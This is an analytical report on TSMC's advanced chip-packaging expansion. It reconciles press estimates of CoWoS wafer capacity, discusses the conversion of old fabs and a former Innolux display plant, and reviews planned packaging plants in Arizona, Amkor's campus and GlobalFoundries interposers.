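The press reports packaging capacity in different ways, which makes the figures look further apart than they are. CNA reported a rise from 1.3 million to 2 million wafers. TVBS News reported that CoWoS output rose from about 10,000 wafers a month in 2022 to nearly 70,000 in 2025, and would reach 130,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC gives only a growth rate for CoWoS, more than 80% a year.

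CNA's figures of 1.3 million and 2 million wafers can't be monthly. TSMC shipped 12 million wafers from all its fabs in 2023, or a million a month, and only a small fraction of them went through CoWoS. If CNA's figures are annual, they come to about 108,000 and 167,000 wafers a month.

They are also too low to cover all of TSMC's packaging. The company expected Zhunan alone to handle more than a million wafers a year across its processes. If WMCM capacity rises from 60,000 to 120,000 wafers a month during 2027, it would add about 1.1 million wafers to that year's total. WMCM and CoWoS together would come to around 3 million, not counting InFO or SoIC.

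CoWoS alone fits much better. The table combines the press figures with Epoch AI's collection of industry estimates and extends them to 2027 using TSMC's growth rate. The growth column uses the midpoint of each range.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the previous year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | | TVBS News |
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | 45% | Industry estimates |
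| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 160% | Industry estimates |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 87% | TVBS News |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 to 140,000 | 93% | TVBS News |
| 2027 | 189,000 | 40% | 2022 figure with 80% annual growth |

If capacity rises steadily during 2026 from 70,000 wafers a month to between 130,000 and 140,000, the monthly average is 100,000 to 105,000. That comes to between 1.2 million and 1.26 million wafers for the year, close to CNA's 1.3 million. The same calculation for 2027 gives 1.9 million to 2 million. CNA's numbers are therefore probably annual CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, although Zuhair's article mentions them just after listing three packaging processes.

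The figures may share a source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are correct. An analyst who applied TSMC's growth rate to a published figure for 2022 would get about the same total for 2027 without knowing anything more about TSMC's plants.

### What growth of 80% a year means

The last row of the table depends on which years TSMC's growth rate covers. In June, CNA reported an average growth rate of more than 80% for CoWoS from 2022 to 2027, and a separate rate of more than 90% for SoIC. Brown reported the CoWoS figure as growth over "the next several years".

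If capacity grew 80% a year for five years, it would multiply by nearly 19, from 10,000 wafers a month to 189,000. TSMC says "more than" 80%, so the true figure may be a little higher, and at 82% it would be 200,000. If capacity instead grew 80% in 2027 alone, from about 135,000 wafers a month, it would reach 243,000. Output for the year would then be nearly 2.3 million wafers, well above CNA's figure.

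CNA's version is more likely to be correct. It gives exact years, 2022 to 2027, and TSMC's chart of N3 and N5 capacity from the same season of presentations covers the same period. Tien also used those years when he said that demand for AI and high-performance computing chips would grow elevenfold.

Under that reading, about 70% of the increase planned between 2022 and 2027 will have happened by the end of 2026, and capacity would rise only about 40% in 2027. Because interposers are getting larger, that increase might not raise the number of packages. If all customers moved from 3.5-reticle to 5.5-reticle interposers in one year, the number of packages would fall by 10%.

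Larger interposers may also explain why TSMC plans to increase its CoWoS capacity 19-fold when it expects demand for the chips to grow only 11-fold. A larger share of those chips now needs CoWoS, and each package takes up more of a wafer. The comparison is rough because Brown doesn't give the unit TSMC used to measure demand.

The Liberty Times' *台積電進駐高雄白埔園區 先進封裝設備供應鏈再升級* (2026) reports that Jun He, the vice president in charge of packaging, said in September that demand for advanced packaging was growing by 80% a year and could stay strong until 2029. This rate is for demand, although TSMC uses the same number for capacity. If demand grew by 80% in 2027 while capacity grew by 40%, the shortage would get worse. But TSMC keeps revising its plans. It raised its CoWoS targets for 2026 and 2027 in January, according to TMTPost's sources, and it could add equipment to existing buildings before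 the end of 2027.

Estimates of current capacity also differ for more ordinary reasons. Some are for year-end capacity and others for the year's average, which can be a quarter lower when capacity doubles during the year. An estimate may or may not include wafers that TSMC sends to outside contractors. Since TSMC can shift equipment at some plants between CoWoS and other processes, two analysts can agree on what equipment a plant has and still disagree about its CoWoS capacity.

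### Eighteen plants, or twenty-five

TSMC's official counts of its construction projects are hard to compare with one another or with CNA's seven plants. CNA counted sites, while TSMC seems to count individual buildings, so Chiayi alone could eventually add eight to TSMC's total.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Worldwide | In Taiwan | Outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bor-Zen Tien | 18 | 12 | 6 |
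| Early September | Cliff Hou | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| 15 October | C.C. Wei | Nearly 20 | 13 | 5 or 6 |

Tien's figure of 18 covered 12-inch fabs and packaging plants that were under construction or had recently broken ground. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS and SoIC capacity on AI boom* (2026) gave the same total. Tien said that five of the 18 were packaging plants, which makes this figure the most useful for packaging. The other 13 were wafer fabs, which is consistent with TSMC's decision to spend most of its budget on the front end.

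Hou, a deputy co-chief operating officer, gave the figure of 25 at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). He and Wei gave the same number for Taiwan, so their totals differ in the number of plants abroad. In July Wei had announced at least four more plants for Arizona, and Hou may have included some projects that TSMC had announced but not started.

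张 gives Wei's October figure as nearly 25 projects in the Chinese translation of the call, while AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* gives it as nearly 20 in its English summary. Both list 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas, a total of 18 or 19, so "nearly 20" is the better figure.

Hou said TSMC was expanding five times faster than usual, noting that it had historically added five or six plants a year, but that comparison exaggerates the change. A plant takes around two years or more to build, so a company that adds five or six a year has at least ten or twelve under construction at any time. The 25 plants are about double that number. Tien gave a similar figure in May, saying the pace in 2025 and 2026 was twice the average of the previous seven years.

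Construction of the 13 plants in Taiwan is also spread over a longer period than some reports suggest. IntelliNews described them as under construction in 2026, but Wei said in July that TSMC was building them "over the next several years", according to TSMC. Neither he nor Hou said how many of the plants were for packaging.

### Kaohsiung and Erlin

Reports after April mentioned two more places in Taiwan. One is the Baipu Industrial Park in the southern city of Kaohsiung. Jun He said on 1 September that TSMC would move into the park to test chipmaking materials and equipment, in cooperation with the economics ministry and the city government. He expected the site to make this testing 25% to 50% more efficient, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to establish advanced packaging hub in Kaohsiung industrial park* (2026).

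IntelliNews reported that the site would have small cleanrooms, laboratories and a training base for packaging engineers. Despite the headline, TSMC does not plan a conventional packaging factory there. The site covers three hectares, a quarter of the land for the first two plants in Chiayi. TSMC will put up two buildings, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan breaks ground on advanced packaging industrial park* (2026).

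Baipu could still affect how fast TSMC expands. A new machine or material has to pass TSMC's tests before the company can use it in production, and a shortage of machines held back CoWoS in 2023. If the Kaohsiung site approves equipment from additional suppliers sooner, TSMC will depend less on the few that already qualify. That matters even more for CoPoS, because its panel tools are still new.

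The other place is Erlin, in the central county of Changhua, where a science park has land for new factories. CNA reported in June that TSMC was considering a packaging plant there, and the company replied that it did not comment on market rumours. A plant in Erlin would give TSMC an eighth packaging site in Taiwan, but it would not reach full output before 2029, even if construction began in early 2027.

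## Converting 8-inch fabs and a former display factory

TSMC can avoid part of the wait for a new plant by putting packaging lines in an existing building. In Tainan, it bought a display factory and converted it into the CoWoS plant AP8. CNA reported in April 2026 that the company also planned to convert 8-inch wafer fabs in Taiwan. That plan is much less certain, because TSMC has confirmed only that it will close two old fabs and reuse the space.

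### The closing of Fab 2 and Fab 5

In July 2025 TSMC announced that it would stop making gallium nitride chips by 31 July 2027. Gallium nitride is a semiconductor that loses less energy than silicon in phone chargers and other power supplies. On 12 August the company said it would also end production on 6-inch wafers within two years and keep consolidating its 8-inch capacity, according to The Star's *TSMC to phase out 6-inch wafer production over two years* (2025). Customers learned that Fab 2, TSMC's only 6-inch fab, and Fab 5, an 8-inch fab, would stop production by the end of 2027, according to a Liberty Times report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Phases Out Legacy Production* (2025).

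The press linked the closures to packaging almost immediately. DQ India's *TSMC to exit GaN production by July 2027* mentioned the conversion in its headline. According to the industry site Design & Reuse, local media expected Fab 2 to become an advanced assembly site, although TSMC had not disclosed its plans. Commercial Times reported, more narrowly, that TSMC would move staff from its 8-inch fabs into packaging. The idea was therefore at least eight months old when CNA reported it.

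Three days after CNA's report, Wei told investors that TSMC would wind down both fabs and "use available space to optimize the support for leading-edge applications", according to TSMC's transcript. He did not mention packaging, and the phrase could also cover research or support for N2 production. Both fabs are in Hsinchu, close to TSMC's research headquarters and one of its N2 sites. Wei said on the same call that TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because production and research have to work closely together. Packaging is still the most likely use for at least some of the space, since it is the leading-edge work that fits most easily into an old building.

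CNA also wrote of 8-inch fabs in the plural, but Fab 5 is the only one Wei said would close. TSMC lists four 8-inch fabs in Taiwan and two more in the United States and China, and others could close too. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Set to Shift 80% of 8-Inch Output to Affiliate VIS* (2026), chip designers told Economic Daily News in February 2026 that TSMC made about five million 8-inch wafers a year and would gradually move about 80% of them to Vanguard International Semiconductor, an affiliated Taiwanese chipmaker. If the six fabs are of similar size, each makes about 830,000 wafers a year, so moving four million would empty nearly five of them.

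TSMC has not confirmed a transfer on that scale. In July, Wei said the company continued to "increase, not decrease" its capacity for older processes in the more valuable segments, according to TSMC. His examples were 12-inch fabs in Japan and Germany, so the remark does not rule out a retreat from 8-inch wafers in Taiwan. He did not name another fab for closure in his prepared remarks in April or July.

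### Where the old products go

The gallium nitride business is tiny. TrendForce reported that TSMC made 3,000 to 4,000 six-inch wafers a month and that more than half went to one customer, Navitas, which is moving to the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. A six-inch wafer has a quarter the area of a 12-inch one, so a year's production equals 9,000 to 12,000 of the larger wafers, compared with TSMC's total annual capacity of more than 17 million.

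TSMC offered customers a final production schedule for the silicon chips made in the two fabs, and help moving production to other fabs, including 12-inch ones. Moving a chip can take a long time because the designer may have to adapt it to a slightly different process and test it again, and a buyer such as a carmaker may insist on approving the result. This is probably why TSMC gave more than two years' notice.

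Vanguard is the other destination. Its five 8-inch fabs had a combined average capacity of 286,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 3.4 million a year, so an extra four million would slightly more than double it. TSMC has twice sold Vanguard 8-inch machines in recent years and has licensed it gallium nitride technology. But Vanguard also needs cleanroom space for the machines, and its fabs were full in early 2026. It told customers that prices would rise by 10% to 15% from April.

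TSMC announced in May that it would cut its stake in Vanguard from about 27% to 19% to concentrate on its core business (*台積公司擬出售8.1%世界先進公司股權*, 2026). It said the sale would not affect their cooperation, which includes the licence and the silicon interposers that Vanguard makes for TSMC.

Samsung also plans to close one of its three 8-inch fabs at Giheung, South Korea, in the second half of 2026. Such closures may be one reason Vanguard can raise its prices. TSMC is therefore giving up 8-inch capacity while some customers would pay more for it. Wei said in July that demand for older processes was weak outside a few areas, but he included power-management chips, a typical 8-inch product, among the exceptions.

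### What carries over from an old fab

A closed fab comes with land, a building and a cleanroom, where fans and filters keep dust out of the air. It also has a grid connection, a supply of very pure water, waste-treatment equipment, and permits for all of these. TSMC would have to amend some permits, because CoWoS involves a lot of copper plating and its wastewater differs from a gallium nitride line's. Still, changing a permit is usually easier than finding a new site with enough electricity and water. Hsinchu is crowded, and Economic Daily News listed limited floor space among the problems holding back TSMC's growth.

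TSMC can reuse almost none of the production machines, which are worth more to Vanguard than to TSMC. An 8-inch machine has robot arms, wafer holders and process chambers built for a disc 200 millimetres across, so a 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafer does not fit inside. Making interposers on 8-inch wafers wouldn't solve the problem, because each wafer holds at most three interposers of 5.5 reticles, compared with up to nine on a 12-inch wafer.

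Turning Fab 5 into a packaging plant means stripping the building and fitting it out again. By contrast, TSMC reuses 85% to 90% of the tools when it converts N5 lines to N3, according to Tom's Hardware. Those two processes are closely related, and the conversion takes place within the same modern fab.

An older building is better suited to packaging than to N3 production, mainly because packaging uses much coarser wiring. A speck of dust 50 nanometres across can join two wires inside an N3 processor, but it is only a sixteenth as wide as the finest lines in a CoWoS-L interposer. Vibration is also less of a problem, because it blurs a pattern only if the movement is large compared with the details. And since an interposer has no transistors, traces of metal that would spoil a processor do less harm. That matters in a fab that has handled gallium, which changes how silicon conducts.

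N3 also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes, uses about a megawatt of power and needs a reinforced floor and a ceiling high enough for a crane. An N3 wafer passes through so many steps that an efficient fab needs a very large cleanroom, or several linked ones. A packaging line is shorter, and TSMC can split it between buildings, making interposers in one and mounting chips on them in another.

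SoIC tolerates less contamination than CoWoS because it uses hybrid bonding, in which a single particle can hold two dies apart over an area much wider than the particle itself. An old cleanroom would therefore need more upgrading for SoIC than for CoWoS.

Some buildings will be unsuitable even for CoWoS. Modern 12-inch plants move wafers on rails under the ceiling, partly because the wafers are heavy. A set of 25 weighs about 3.2 kilograms without its box, compared with 1.3 kilograms for 25 8-inch wafers. A low or weak ceiling may rule out rails, and the alternatives, carts or floor robots, take up aisle space. Grinding machines and moulding presses are also heavy, and an upper floor that TSMC built for lighter 8-inch tools may not support them. Testing hundreds of AI accelerators at once takes a lot of power and cooling, because each can draw more than a kilowatt. Without figures for the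 floors and ceilings of Fab 2 and Fab 5, outsiders can't tell how much of either building TSMC could use.

### AP8, from display panels to CoWoS

Innolux closed its Tainan line at the end of 2023. The line was generation 5.5, meaning it made panels from glass sheets about 1.3 by 1.5 metres. TrendForce (2024) explained that small lines like this one were increasingly uncompetitive because competitors could make screens more cheaply from larger sheets.

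TSMC signed the purchase of the Innolux plant on 15 August 2024 for NT$17.14 billion ($531 million). It said only that it would use the plant for future operations, without specifying CoWoS or packaging on panels (Taipei Times, 2024). According to Focus Taiwan, some analysts guessed panels because engineers from the two companies had met and Innolux knew how to handle large sheets of glass. They were wrong about at least the plant's first years, when TSMC used it for CoWoS on ordinary 12-inch wafers.

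A display factory suits that work well. The transistors in a screen have details a few micrometres wide, much like the wiring in CoWoS-R, so the cleanroom was already about clean enough. Machines that process large glass sheets are also bulky, so a building designed for them has high ceilings, wide aisles and strong floors. An 8-inch fab may have none of these. TSMC had no use for the display machines.

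Innolux expected a profit of about NT$14.7 billion on the sale. Ignoring taxes and fees, that implies the plant was worth roughly NT$2.4 billion in Innolux's accounts. TSMC paid about seven times that, probably to save time. Other companies were also buying display factories in southern Taiwan, where the supply is limited. The American memory maker Micron was expected to buy two in Tainan from another display company, AUO. In January 2026 the packaging contractor SPIL paid NT$14.85 billion for a different Innolux factory nearby. SPIL spent nearly NT$32 billion on former display plants in just over a month, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Upgrades Central Taiwan 28/22nm Fab to 4nm* (2026).

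### How much time the conversion saved

TSMC opened AP8 on 2 April 2025, seven and a half months after signing. The building was probably ready for machines by then but not yet producing packages. In September 2024 China Times had expected production to start in the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024). By December Commercial Times expected small-scale output by the end of 2025. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reported on 27 January 2026 that the plant was mass-producing CoWoS. The date of the first output is unknown, but it was no more than about 17 months after the purchase.

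| Stage | AP8, converted | Chiayi, newly built |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Purchase, August 2024 | Construction, May 2024 |
| Mass production | By January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Time taken | 17 months at most | About 25 months |

The conversion was therefore at least eight months faster than the Chiayi project. Most of that time was saved before equipment installation began. TSMC started installing equipment in Chiayi's Phase 1 plant only in December 2025, according to TVBS News' *TSMC opens doors to Chiayi fab amid booming AI chip demand* (2026), about 19 months after work on the site began. The archaeological finds there caused some of that delay.

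The advantage is smaller against TSMC's fastest new buildings, which Jun He says took a year and a half to construct. His figure probably excludes installing and starting the machines, which AP8's 17 months include, so the conversion was still faster, but by months rather than years. A new site also needs planning approval and roads before construction starts, and neither He's figure nor Chiayi's 25 months includes that time.

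Supply-chain sources estimated in late 2024 that AP8 had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of capacity. Commercial Times thought this was too much for CoWoS alone, since TSMC was then planning only 90,000 wafers a month across all its sites by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). The newspaper expected SoIC, panel packaging and optical components to share the space. Demand then outgrew the plan, and Tom's Hardware, drawing on a DIGITIMES report, expected AP8 to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026.

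That would be about 30% of the company-wide, year-end total of 130,000 to 140,000 wafers a month that TVBS News reported. It would also account for up to three-fifths of the growth during 2026 if the plant started the year with little output. Forty thousand wafers hold 560,000 packages of 3.5 reticles each, or 280,000 to 360,000 packages of 5.5 reticles, before subtracting any that fail.

TSMC can't repeat this schedule at Fab 5. Innolux had shut its line months before selling the factory, but TSMC will run Fab 5 until some time in 2027 and then has to clear it. If the refit starts in January 2028 and takes as long as AP8's, mass production would begin around the middle of 2029. If TSMC instead started a new plant in early 2027 and built it at Chiayi's pace, the plant would be ready slightly sooner. TSMC could gain a few months at Fab 5 by emptying the gallium nitride areas first, after July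 2027, and ordering machines in advance. But the old fabs mainly offer space and utilities in Hsinchu, and converting them can't ease the shortage of 2026 and 2027.

### What TSMC gives up

Chips made on nodes older than 7 nanometres brought in 26% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 23% in the second, mostly from 12-inch fabs. Five million 8-inch wafers have the same area as about 2.2 million 12-inch wafers, or 13% of TSMC's capacity, but they sell for far less. At an assumed $500 each, they would bring in $2.5 billion a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue of $122 billion. If Fab 5 is average in size, it would account for about $400 million of that.

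A CoWoS wafer earns much more than an 8-inch wafer. Epoch AI estimated the cost of packaging a B200 at about $1,100, and a wafer holds 14 of them, for a total of roughly $15,000 per wafer. At that rate, AP8's 40,000 wafers a month would bring in more than $7 billion a year. TSMC's revenue is lower if the estimate includes substrates that TSMC buys from other companies. Even at half the rate, AP8 would earn more than all of TSMC's 8-inch fabs combined.

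The gap in profit is smaller than the gap in revenue. TSMC depreciated most of the cost of its old machines long ago, and Wendell Huang said in April that gross margins on a node are generally very high once its equipment is depreciated. A packaging plant needs new machines. AP8's building cost less than a fifth of the $2.9 billion TSMC planned to spend on its whole packaging plant at Tongluo, which suggests that machines and cleanroom equipment account for most of a plant's cost. Reusing Fab 5 would save the cost of a building, but TSMC would still have to pay for the equipment.

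TSMC will also keep some of the old revenue, since some customers will move to its 12-inch fabs. The larger risk may be to its reputation. Wei often names customer trust as one of the foundations of the business, and makers of power and car chips want the same part from the same fab for many years. He said TSMC could fully support its existing customers without Fab 2 and Fab 5, but Navitas had to find another manufacturer.

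All of this assumes that floor space limits packaging. If machines are scarcer, as they were in 2023, another cleanroom will stand empty until they arrive. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. On the April call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan said cleanroom space seemed to be a constraint, but by October Huang was describing equipment supply as tight.

### Old fabs that go to logic instead

TSMC's larger old fabs already use 12-inch wafers, so they suit both packaging and newer chips. The clearest example of one being used for newer chips instead of packaging is Fab 15A in Taichung, which makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips. Economic Daily News reported in May 2026 that TSMC was upgrading it to 4 nanometres, part of the N5 family, for more than NT$100 billion (about $3 billion). The newspaper's supply-chain sources said some of the old machines were going to TSMC's new fab in Dresden, Germany, which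 will make the same kinds of chip and should begin mass production in 2027.

| Site | Old use | Reported new use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP8, Tainan | Display panels | CoWoS | Producing by January 2026 |
| Fab 2, Hsinchu | 6-inch wafers | "Leading-edge applications"; packaging according to the press | Closes by the end of 2027 |
| Fab 5, Hsinchu | 8-inch wafers, mainly gallium nitride | Same as Fab 2 | Closes by the end of 2027 |
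| Fab 14, Tainan (part) | 12-inch wafers, 90 to 40 nanometres | Not announced; analysts link it to packaging | Gradual cut by 2028 |
| Fab 15A, Taichung | 12-inch wafers, 28 and 22 nanometres | 4-nanometre chips | Reported under way in May 2026 |

If the report is right, an older building can take extreme ultraviolet machines after enough reconstruction. Fab 15A has the advantage that TSMC designed it for 12-inch production, with the matching transport system, and it stands beside Fab 15B, which mainly makes 7-nanometre chips. The upgrade could also ease TSMC's wider shortage of wafers. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported that in October the company was still moving N5 capacity to N3. Each line that switches reduces capacity for the N5 family, and Fab 15A could replace some of it.

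The likely reason TSMC would choose logic for this site is that packaging can go into a display factory or to a contractor, while few sites can offer the building a 4-nanometre line needs. Revenue per wafer doesn't explain the choice. Epoch AI assumed a price of $17,000 for a wafer of the B200's processors, hardly more than the $15,000 or so for a CoWoS wafer, even though the processor wafer needs many more steps and much more floor space.

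Fab 14 in Tainan may be a better candidate for packaging than the 8-inch fabs. The research firm Counterpoint expects TSMC to cut the fab's capacity for 90- to 40-nanometre chips by 15% to 20% by 2028, partly to free resources for packaging (Lai, 2026, *TSMC to Cut Fab14 Mature-Node Capacity by 15%-20%*). Those resources include cleanroom space, according to Finviz's *Taiwan Semiconductor Shrinks Old Chip Lines, Goes All-In On Next-Gen Tech*. Mynavi News puts the cut at about 50,000 wafers a month.

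TSMC would lose almost no sales from the cut. Those lines run at about 80% of capacity, so with 15% less capacity the same orders would fill 94% of what remained, and with 20% less they would fill all of it. Fabs in Kumamoto and Dresden will take some of the work and machines. The freed space would have 12-inch wafer transport and be in the same city as AP8, and TSMC could start using it in stages before Fab 5 closes. But TSMC is also adding two N3 fabs in Tainan, and Counterpoint's account of how TSMC will use the space is an analyst's interpretation, not a company announcement.

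## Arizona: packaging in the United States

While TSMC looks for more packaging space in Taiwan, its Arizona site has a working wafer fab but no packaging plant. The fab makes 4-nanometre chips, part of the N5 family. By July 2026 it was increasing output and contributing to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple have chips made in Arizona, but in April most of these still went to Taiwan for packaging, according to a Reuters report cited in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

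### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

A batch of 25 wafers carrying processor dies for Nvidia's B200 costs about $425,000 and weighs 3.2 kilograms. TSMC says yields in Arizona are comparable to those in Taiwan, so at the 60% yield assumed earlier, the batch contains about 975 working dies, enough for nearly 490 accelerators.

TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) cites a Liberty Times report that wafers from the American fab go to Taiwan for assembly and testing. TSMC packages the dies there with HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, and the finished accelerators go to a server maker. If the buyer is an American data centre, the silicon crosses the Pacific again.

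TSMC doesn't publish how long the round trip takes. Phoenix and Taipei are about 11,000 kilometres apart, or roughly 14 hours by direct flight. With trucking, customs and handling, each crossing probably takes a few days, so the detour may add one to two weeks to a process that already takes several months. This delays each chip but doesn't reduce how many chips TSMC can finish in a month.

The freight is also cheap. If boxes and padding bring the batch to 10 kilograms and air freight costs $10 a kilogram, the flight to Taiwan costs about 20 cents per accelerator. Tying up $425,000 for an extra week at 10% annual interest adds less than $2 per accelerator. The return trip costs more because finished accelerators are heavier and contain expensive memory, but the total is still tiny compared with the production cost of about $6,400 each.

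The more serious problem is exposure to a crisis in Taiwan. If a blockade, war or severe earthquake closed TSMC's packaging lines there, production of AI chips from Arizona wafers would stop too. The fab could keep making wafers while its supplies lasted, but the wafers would pile up in Phoenix. Intel packages chips in the United States, but it uses its own processes, and a chip designed for CoWoS can't simply be moved to them.

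### TSMC's Arizona plants

In December 2025, sources told the Liberty Times that TSMC could no longer wait for a new packaging site outside its Arizona campus. They expected the company to use land reserved for the campus's sixth phase instead. If construction went smoothly, TSMC could begin installing equipment by the end of 2027 and then start trial production.

By April 2026 TSMC had broken ground at its Arizona campus. Brown reported that Kevin Zhang, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, told reporters it aimed for initial production before 2029. According to TrendForce, CNA's institutional and supply-chain sources expected volume production at the first plant in 2028 and at a second between 2029 and 2030.

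The dates for the first plant are closer than they appear, since "before 2029" also means 2028 at the latest. But Zhang promised only initial production, so TSMC could meet his target by packaging its first chips in December 2028, with volume production following in 2029. His version deserves more weight because he speaks for the company.

Volume production in 2028 is possible if little goes wrong. Chiayi took about 25 months from the start of construction to mass production, and at that pace a plant begun by April 2026 would be ready by May 2028. Arizona's second wafer fab is a more local comparison. In July, Chen reported that its equipment would start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026, and by October TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张. If the packaging plant also needs about three quarters after its first machines arrive at the end of 2027,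 it would reach volume production around autumn 2028.

The reports also differ on which packaging technologies the plants will use. Zhang spoke of expanding CoWoS and 3D chip stacking, while CNA's sources expected mainly SoIC and CoPoS. TrendForce's summary doesn't make clear whether the sources meant both plants or only the second. Their description fits the second much better, because TSMC expects to begin mass-producing CoPoS packages between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and will probably do so first in Taiwan, close to its engineers. The first Arizona plant is therefore more likely to open with CoWoS, SoIC or both.

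There should be plenty of U.S.-made wafers to package. Economic Daily News reported that customers had already reserved nearly all the output of TSMC's third Arizona fab. Chen says the fab will receive its first equipment in September 2027.

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. The new money is for more packaging plants and for wafer fabs at 2 nanometres and below. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said it would probably pay for a combined total of four or more fabs and packaging plants. He said the schedule for opening them would "depend on the market situation", according to TSMC. In October he said the company was also evaluating sites outside Arizona, including in Texas.

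### Amkor's campus

Amkor, the largest packaging and testing contractor based in the United States, is building a campus near TSMC's. The first phase will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, and Liberty Times' sources expected production to begin in 2028.

In June 2026, TSMC signed a 10-year agreement to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor in Arizona (Amkor, 2026). The agreement builds on a 2024 memorandum of understanding, according to ABC15's *tsmc amkor lock in 10 year deal for advanced packaging*. New Kerala's *TSMC and Amkor Sign 10-Year Deal to Boost US Chip Packaging* (2026) reports that the memorandum covered CoWoS. Because TSMC is the buyer, a chip designer could order a finished package from TSMC and let TSMC arrange Amkor's part of the work.

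The agreement is a framework, and Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) gives no wafer volumes, prices or start date for it. The agreement shows that TSMC intends to use the campus, but not how much of it.

Nvidia made a firmer commitment a month later, on 23 July, when it agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the United States, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). A prepayment gives the contractor cash for buildings and machines before it has anything to sell, and shifts some of the risk to the customer.

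In September, Amkor announced a second phase of 60,000 square metres and raised the planned investment to about $12 billion. It said customer commitments exceeded the space in the first phase, which had not yet opened. Amkor expects to begin building the second phase in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. Almost two-thirds of the campus's planned cleanroom space will therefore add little or no packaging capacity before 2030.

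### Interposers from New York

On 8 October 2026 the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement with TSMC to make silicon interposers for CoWoS at its fab in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries expects volume production to start rising in the first half of 2028. The company mostly makes less advanced chips, as Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) notes, but interposers don't need advanced transistors.

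GlobalFoundries will take over the early part of the CoWoS process, making the interposer and parts with embedded capacitors. The company called Malta the first American source of such interposers, according to Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*. Another plant must then mount the processors and memory on the interposer and attach the module to a substrate. If the Arizona packaging plants open late, Malta's first interposers will have to go to Taiwan as well.

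Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* identifies the product as an interposer for CoWoS-S. That limits its use for the largest accelerators, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips already use CoWoS-L. The capacitor parts might also go into CoWoS-L packages, but the announcement doesn't specify this.

The contract is fairly small, averaging $400 million a year. Neither company has published a price, but if an interposer wafer costs $2,000 to $4,000, the contract would buy 8,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. TSMC's growth rate implies a total CoWoS capacity of about 189,000 wafers a month in 2027, so Malta would supply 4% to 9% of that. Output would be lower during the first year, although the agreement allows for later expansion.

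### What still comes from abroad

Tom's Hardware wrote that the interposer deal would let TSMC's customers brand their products as completely made and packaged in America, but that would be an exaggeration for an AI accelerator.

| Part or step | Main location in 2026 | American plans |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Taiwan, some in Arizona | N3 production in Arizona from 2027 |
| Silicon interposers | Taiwan | Malta, from the first half of 2028 |
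| HBM | South Korea, Taiwan and Japan | Not part of the TSMC, Amkor or GlobalFoundries plans |
| Substrates | Japan and Taiwan | Not part of these plans |
| Mounting the chips, final assembly and testing | Taiwan | Amkor and TSMC in Arizona, from 2028 |

HBM accounts for about 45% of the B200's production cost. The US Federal Trade Commission allows an unqualified "Made in USA" label only if "all or virtually all" of a product is American. A package with Korean memory on a Japanese substrate would not qualify. SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would build a plant in Indiana to assemble HBM stacks starting in 2028, but the memory dies would still come from South Korea.

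Some of these imports also depend on Taiwan. Micron makes memory there, and TSMC makes base dies for HBM stacks, so a crisis in Taiwan could interrupt even Korean HBM. An Arizona packaging line could then run only until its stocks of memory and substrates ran out. Companies could reduce this risk by storing several months' supply in the United States, but while HBM is scarce, stockpiling it would leave less for accelerators.

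American packaging would remove one way for a crisis to stop production. It would matter most in a short disruption, when Arizona could package its own dies using stock on hand. It would not help the much larger number of accelerators whose processors come from Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that the company would raise its capacity "substantially" in 2027 through its Taiwanese suppliers, and called Taiwan "absolutely critical" to the chip supply chain, according to the Taipei Times.

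### How much the plants add before 2029

None of the new American plants should produce anything in volume before 2028.

| Project | Expected date | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries interposers, Malta | Ramp-up from the first half of 2028 | GlobalFoundries |
| Amkor, first phase | Production from 2028 | Liberty Times' sources |
| TSMC, first Arizona packaging plant | Volume production in 2028 | CNA's sources |
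| Same plant | Initial production before 2029 | Kevin Zhang, TSMC |
| Amkor, second phase | Construction complete by the end of 2029 | Amkor |
| TSMC, second Arizona packaging plant | Ramp-up in 2029–2030 | CNA's sources |
| Further TSMC plants from the July plan | No date | C.C. Wei, TSMC |

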